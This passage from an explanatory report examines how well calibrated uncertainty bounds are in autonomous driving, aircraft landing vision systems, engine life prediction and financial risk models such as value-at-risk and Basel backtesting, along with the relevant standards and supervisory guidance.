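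A camera running at 30 frames per second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but successive frames show almost the same scene, so a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. Suppose 30 encounters supply 100 frames each, and misses within an encounter have a correlation of 0.9. The 3,000 frames then carry about as much information as 33 independent cases. Even if the model misses nothing, they could show only that its miss rate is below about 9%.

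### Distance and trajectory prediction on the road

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister et al., 2017) proposes using Bayesian deep learning throughout an autonomous vehicle. Each component would estimate its own uncertainty and pass it to the next, because an early error can affect everything that follows. Public research does not establish whether the driverless cars now on the road work this way. The practice is not standard even among researchers. Most methods for predicting vehicles' paths give only a point estimate, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026).

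Methods that estimate uncertainty can still get its size badly wrong. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, studied neural networks that estimate distance from a single camera. They divided each error by the standard deviation the network predicted, then scaled the median so that a calibrated network would score 1. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset, the MonoProb network scored 1.94 overall and above 3 for the nearest objects. All the other uncertainty estimates they tested were also miscalibrated, by factors between 0.6 and 6.

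Their simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one constant, which they find by comparing the network's distances with distances calculated from pairs of cameras. The last column of the table shows what MonoProb's scores would mean for a 99.9% bound like the one in the braking example, if the errors followed a bell curve.

| Test | Error relative to stated uncertainty | Failures of a 99.9% bound |
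|---|---|---|
| KITTI, uncorrected | 1.94 | 5.6% |
| KITTI, nearest objects, uncorrected | over 3 | over 15% |
| KITTI, corrected | 0.96 | 0.07% |
| nuScenes, with the KITTI correction | 1.4 | 1.4% |

On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the corrected bound would still fail 14 times as often as claimed. A single constant also leaves the uncertainty too small for the nearest objects on KITTI, where there is the least room for error. Kim and Huang largely fixed this by retraining the network's uncertainty output to predict where its distance estimates would disagree with a second network's. This method cannot detect errors that both networks share.

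Errors on the road could be larger than these tests suggest. Kim and Huang followed the usual protocol and rescaled the predicted distances in each image so that their median matched the true median, which is not available in a car on the road.

Chugh and Dorn use three seconds of a vehicle's past motion to predict its path on German highways over the next five seconds. Their network outputs a mean and a variance for the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate. They sample from these distributions and use a physical model of the vehicle to convert the samples into paths. An ensemble or dropout provides the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the law of total variance splits the uncertainty about position into epistemic and aleatoric parts. A conformal step with 685 calibration cases then adjusts the size of the prediction regions.

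On 2,747 test cases, nominal 95% regions had 95.4% coverage with the ensemble and 95.7% with dropout. The ensemble's intervals were 19% narrower on average. This coverage applies to each moment separately, so the share of vehicles that stay inside their regions for the full five seconds is probably lower. Even with no misses, 2,747 cases would be too few to support a 99.9% bound. The study did not test the model on other kinds of road.

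Some changes of setting reduce coverage much more than others. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a non-Bayesian predictor that assumes each vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. It uses 49,787 vehicle paths from nuScenes and draws a conformal circle around each vehicle's predicted position six seconds ahead. A radius of 24 m gave 90% coverage. Errors in Boston and Singapore were almost the same size, so moving between the cities would have made little difference. But when the researchers calibrated the circles on vehicles driving straight and tested them on turning ones, coverage fell to 67%.

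Restoring 90% coverage required increasing the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m, and the researchers had to specify in advance how large a shift to allow for. A circle that size could cover a whole intersection, and a car that had to avoid all of it could hardly move in city traffic.

### Locating an aircraft from images of the runway

Aircraft already use error bounds for satellite navigation. The receiver computes a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if an undetected fault has corrupted a satellite signal. If the protection level exceeds the largest safe error for the operation, the crew must rely on other instruments. Researchers at Stanford and Airbus are adapting this approach to cameras that locate an aircraft relative to the runway.

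In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in an image. For each coordinate, it also outputs a standard deviation, typically about 1 pixel. On 1,261 validation images, these standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, a one-sided 99.9% bound would fail about five times as often as it should if the errors are normally distributed. The standard deviations account only for noise, and the researchers warn that on unfamiliar images the network may output small standard deviations even when its predictions are wrong.

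They therefore add a geometric check. The runway's true dimensions are known, so the software can look for the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners. It then measures the remaining mismatch relative to the predicted standard deviations. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible view of the runway fitted those corners, so the check could flag the error. When the researchers introduced the same error into the other images, the mismatch clearly separated the faulty predictions from the normal ones. But if all the corners shift together, a different position may fit them perfectly, and the check will then miss the error.

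By Valentin and colleagues' own description of the test, larger standard deviations make the mismatch look smaller, so the check misses more faults. This contradicts their claim that standard deviations slightly larger than necessary keep the check sensitive. The 20% correction would improve the intervals but could weaken the check if it were too large.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extend this work to calculate protection levels. They allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and split it equally between noise and undetected faults. For each position coordinate,

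protection level = largest likely error from an undetected fault + 4.6 × standard deviation

To find the first term, they consider a fault in each corner in turn. For each fault, they look for the direction of error that moves the estimated position most while leaving the smallest mismatch, then for the largest error in that direction that the check could plausibly miss.

In simulations with the aircraft 2 km from the runway, the protection level for distance along the approach was over 700 m. It fell below 140 m when other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, because from straight ahead a change in pitch looks much like a change in distance. At 1 km, using 30 points along the runway instead of its four corners also reduced the protection level, from over 400 m to below 26 m.

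Testing a risk of 1 in 100,000 directly would take about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. The calculation avoids this, but its assumptions need evidence. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner prediction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, and confirming that rate would take about 30,000 independent predictions without a fault.

They also assume that faults occur independently, and with four corners the method can allow for only one fault at a time. If sun glare or a similar problem affected a second corner in one-tenth of fault cases, the chance of a double fault would be about 1 in 25,000, four times the entire risk allowance.

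### Predicting the remaining life of engine parts

Maintenance planners can use the same kind of bound to decide when to replace a part. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) predicts the remaining life of compressors with a Gaussian process and proposes removing a compressor when the lower end of the 95% prediction interval reaches the safety threshold, without waiting for the best estimate to reach it. If the interval is equal-tailed and calibrated, the remaining life still has a 2.5% chance of being below that lower end. That risk may be acceptable for scheduling repairs but is far too high if a failure could bring down an aircraft.

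In three test scenarios, the intervals had coverage of 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8%. They were wide early in a compressor's life and narrower near the end. The paper concludes that the intervals are accurate at every stage, but average coverage could be good even if coverage near the end were poor, and the late predictions determine when to remove the part.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports similar results on four datasets, where 95% intervals had coverage of 93.5% to 95.2%. The only uncertainty its network estimates is noise in the data, so the intervals may not widen for an engine with an unfamiliar fault. In the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, an unfamiliar fault was one of the hard shifts that greatly reduced coverage.

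### What transport standards ask for

Three standards cover the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends basing an AI system's safety requirements partly on a definition of the inputs it must handle and on weaknesses that emerge in operation.

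*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the AI component's targets, such as error rates and probabilities, as given. Engineers are supposed to derive them from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, using the other two standards. The paper argues that this derivation is missing for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

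The gap matters for the braking example because the regression doesn't determine whether 99.9% is high enough. If a car makes ten distance predictions a day, an obstacle will be closer than its bound about once every 100 days. The 4.5 m margin would make most of these misses harmless, but a fleet of 10,000 cars would have about 100 misses a day.

Developers can also meet an error-rate target without putting an interval around each prediction. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that an independent monitor can count as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 if it detects failures and switches the vehicle to a safe state, and that such a monitor also supports compliance with ISO/PAS 8800. These accounts suggest that the road standards accept calibrated bounds as one kind of evidence but don't require them.

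The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is still developing rules for machine learning in aviation, based on its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link the rules to the section of the AI Act that contains the articles on accuracy and human oversight. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025. A second, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

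The first proposal includes "acceptable means of compliance", according to its title in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). These are not binding in EU aviation law, and a company can propose another way to satisfy the underlying rule. Even if EASA recommended probabilistic bounds as an acceptable means of compliance, developers could offer other evidence.

Satellite navigation has stricter rules. International and US aviation standards require protection levels, as Bruvik and colleagues explain, and years of monitoring data support the fault probabilities used to calculate them. No comparable record exists for neural networks that locate runways.

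## Using uncertainty bounds in finance

A bank can check a bound on its trading losses every day, but someone saving for retirement may wait 30 years to learn whether a forecast was right. Parameter uncertainty also affects the saver's forecast far more than the bank's bound.

Suppose the yearly return on a stock index has a standard deviation σ of 16%, and the posterior for its average, μ, has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. About 41 years of data would give that precision. Returns here are log returns, which add up from year to year. If the years are independent, the noise in the total return over T years has variance Tσ². An error in the estimate of μ repeats every year, so its variance grows with the square of T:

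variance of the total return = Tσ² + T²Var(μ)

| Years | Standard deviation from noise alone | Predictive standard deviation | Share of variance from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 points | 16 points | 2% |
| 10 | 51 points | 56 points | 20% |
| 30 | 88 points | 115 points | 42% |
| 50 | 113 points | 169 points | 55% |

Every year shares the same error in the estimated average return, just as the clinic's 100 patients at dose 20 all shared one error in the fitted line. If the estimated average return is 5% a year after inflation, a plug-in calculation, which treats that estimate as exact, gives a 4% chance that the investor has less money after 30 years than at the start. Including parameter uncertainty raises this chance to 10%.

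Only a longer price record gives a better estimate of the average log return. Collecting prices more often over the same period does not help, because the prices in between cancel out and the average depends only on the first and last. Daily prices do give a much better estimate of volatility than yearly ones.

### Bayesian studies of stock returns

*On the Predictability of Stock Returns* (Kandel and Stambaugh, 1995) studies an investor who divides money between stocks and cash. The investor starts with vague beliefs and updates them with a regression of monthly stock returns on variables such as the dividend yield (the past year's dividends divided by the current price). The paper finds that the current yield can greatly affect how much the investor should put in stocks, even when a standard test would not reject the hypothesis that returns are unpredictable.

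*Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable* (Barberis, 2000) regresses monthly US stock returns from 1927 to 1995 on the dividend yield. The yield explains only 0.4% of the variance in returns, and its coefficient of 0.258 has a standard error of 0.143, so it is not quite significant at the 5% level. Yet if the coefficient is right, a yield one percentage point higher raises the expected annual return by about 3 percentage points. Monthly returns are noisy enough to obscure an effect of this size, but an investor should still give it some weight.

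Kandel and Stambaugh looked one month ahead. Barberis extended the horizon to ten years, using US returns from 1952 to 1995 and an investor who chooses between a stock index and Treasury bills. In the simplest model, returns are independent and have a constant average. The posterior for the average monthly return in excess of Treasury bills had a mean of 0.50% and a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, or about 6% and 2.2 points a year.

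An investor who treats the parameter estimates as exact and never rebalances would hold the same share of stocks at every horizon. For a moderately cautious investor with a ten-year horizon, allowing for parameter uncertainty cuts that share by about 10 percentage points. If the same investor uses only the last ten years of data, the cut is about 35 points.

Barberis then added the dividend yield as a predictor. When stock prices jump, the yield usually falls, which predicts lower returns later. Gains and losses therefore partly cancel over time, a pattern called mean reversion. With the parameters fixed at their estimates, this reduces the standard deviation of the ten-year return from 45% to 24%, so stocks look much safer in the long run. But the strength of the effect is uncertain, and a more cautious investor who ignores this can put over 30 percentage points too much into stocks at a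 ten-year horizon. Long-term investors in this model who allow for the uncertainty still usually hold more stocks than short-term ones.

*Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Pastor and Stambaugh, 2009) used 206 years of US data and reached the opposite conclusion. In their main model, the predictive variance per year is about 45% higher at a 30-year horizon than at one year, and about 80% higher at 50 years. If the expected return never changed, the formula above would give an increase of only about 24% at 50 years.

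The rest comes from an expected return that drifts over time and that nobody observes directly. Pastor and Stambaugh split the predictive variance into five parts:

- noise in each year's return
- mean reversion, which reduces the variance
- uncertainty about future expected returns
- uncertainty about the current expected return
- uncertainty about the model's parameters

At a 30-year horizon, mean reversion has a larger effect than the noise, but uncertainty about future expected returns nearly offsets that effect. The parameter term is about two-thirds as large as the noise term, and parameter uncertainty also affects the other four terms.

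Pastor and Stambaugh differ from Barberis mainly in what they assume about the predictors. Barberis assumes that the dividend yield captures the expected return completely once the coefficients are known, while Pastor and Stambaugh also allow for an unobserved predictor. On quarterly data since 1952, their 50-year variance per year is 0.6 times the short-run figure if the observed predictors are complete, and 1.3 to 1.4 times if they are not. As with the straight line at dose 20, the result depends on an assumption about the form of the model, which here determines whether the long-run variance per year is lower or higher than the short-run figure.

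An investor could believe that stocks are probably less volatile in the long run and still face more uncertainty at long horizons. Pastor and Stambaugh estimate a 63% probability that the true variance per year is lower over 30 years than over one year. But the posterior for the ratio of the 30-year variance to the one-year variance has a long upper tail, and its mean is 1.34. The predictive variance reflects the unlikely cases as well as the likely ones.

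The prior also affects long-run variance. Barberis mentions that an analyst could reasonably rule out an expected stock return below that of Treasury bills, since few people would hold a risky asset they expected to do worse than a safe one. With that restriction, long-run variance can fall below short-run variance again, even after allowing for parameter uncertainty. *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks* argues that sensible priors are needed because returns contain little signal relative to noise. It also describes work by Pettenuzzo and Timmermann in which the possibility of future breaks in the relationship substantially increases long-run variance.

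A coverage check can't establish whether a 95% interval for a 30-year return is reliable, because 206 years of data contain only six separate 30-year periods. A saver who relies on such an interval is therefore trusting the model and the prior, with almost no evidence about how often these intervals contain the actual return.

### Value-at-risk from a small sample

Banks can test their short-term limits more often. One such limit is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability. For example, if a bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is $2 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100.

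Suppose an analyst has n independent returns from a normal distribution, with sample mean r̄ and sample standard deviation s. The plug-in 99% limit is a return of r̄ − 2.33s. As in the drug trial with unknown noise, the gap between the next return and r̄, divided by s√(1 + 1/n), follows a Student-t distribution, here with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Over repeated samples, the probability of a loss beyond the limit is therefore

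P(t > 2.33/√(1 + 1/n))

With 20 observations, losses exceed a plug-in 99% limit about 1.75% of the time, almost twice as often as they should. The rate drops to 1.23% with 60 observations and 1.05% with 250. Losses exceed a plug-in 99.9% limit based on 20 observations 0.36% of the time, more than three times the stated rate.

With the standard prior and 20 observations, the posterior predictive distribution corrects this by raising the multiplier from 2.33 to 2.60. If a $100 million portfolio has an estimated daily standard deviation of 1% and an average return of zero, its value-at-risk rises from $2.33 million to $2.60 million. With 250 observations, it rises only to $2.35 million.

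This correction still assumes that returns are normal with constant volatility. If daily returns follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, losses will exceed the 99% limit calculated from a normal distribution on 1.5% of days rather than 1%, even if the analyst knows the standard deviation exactly.

Changing volatility can be a bigger problem. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5% on four days in five and 2% on the fifth, which gives an overall standard deviation of 1%. The bank's losses would almost never exceed a fixed limit of 2.33% on calm days but would exceed it on 12% of turbulent ones. Turbulent days tend to cluster, so losses could exceed the limit several times in a few weeks.

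An analyst might estimate volatility from only the most recent 20 days, even when decades of prices are available, so that the limit adapts faster. However, having fewer observations increases parameter uncertainty. A Bayesian model in which volatility varies over time can use the longer record without treating all days alike, but its limits depend on how well it describes the changes in volatility.

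### Backtesting as a coverage check

Backtesting compares past limits with the losses that followed. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, requires it of banks that use their own models to set capital for trading risks. Each day, the bank compares its one-day 99% value-at-risk with its actual profit or loss, and with the profit or loss it would have had if its positions had stayed the same since the previous evening. A loss larger than the value-at-risk is an exception. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two comparisons and uses the higher count.

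Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The standard divides the count into three zones:

- **Green, 0 to 4 exceptions:** the bank's capital multiplier stays at 1.50.
- **Amber, 5 to 9:** the multiplier rises to between 1.70 and 1.92.
- **Red, 10 or more:** the multiplier rises to 2.00, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model.

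The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these zones, assuming the days are independent. The table groups these probabilities by zone.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

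A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should but still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The portfolio with fat-tailed returns, whose limit fails on 1.5% of days, would stay green in about two years out of three. The test is much better at catching models that are badly wrong.

Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If five exceptions were enough to reject a model, the test would reject about 11% of accurate ones, and a higher cutoff would pass more inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee therefore uses an amber zone for ambiguous counts, in which supervisors can ask for more information. More data would help, but distinguishing 98% coverage from 99% with reasonable reliability takes about five years of daily results, and the bank's portfolio, and probably its model, would change in that time.

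The increase in capital is meant to offset the shortfall in coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for normal returns the 99% limit is about 13% larger than the 98% limit. The multiplier rises by about the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70. According to the guidance, fat tails may require larger increases.

A separate test for individual trading desks is more lenient. A desk loses the right to use its internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year. According to the committee's probabilities, a desk whose 99% limits actually have 95% coverage would have 12 or fewer exceptions about half the time.

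The zones also depend only on the number of exceptions, not on their size or timing. The model with a fixed limit would have almost no exceptions in a calm year and about 31 in a year made up entirely of turbulent days, so a green result from the calm year would be no evidence that the limit was safe for the next one. Banks must document and explain every exception, which gives supervisors a chance to notice a cluster, but only after the losses have happened.

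### What supervisors ask about model uncertainty

Most bank models, such as those for loan defaults, fall outside the Basel trading rules. In the US, supervisors' main guidance on them was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. It suggested confidence intervals and ranges of outputs as ways to show a model's uncertainty.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal banking agencies, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and describes good practice as checking a model's assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring its performance as conditions change. It warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose brings "additional uncertainty and risk", but it does not call for putting an interval around each estimate or separating noise from parameter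 uncertainty.

The new guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, reports that the agencies plan to request information about those systems. It also describes international approaches as increasingly divergent.

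In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. It covers the adjustments banks make when a model does not adequately reflect risks and uncertainties. A bank could use a posterior predictive distribution to decide how large an adjustment should be, or it could rely on expert judgment.
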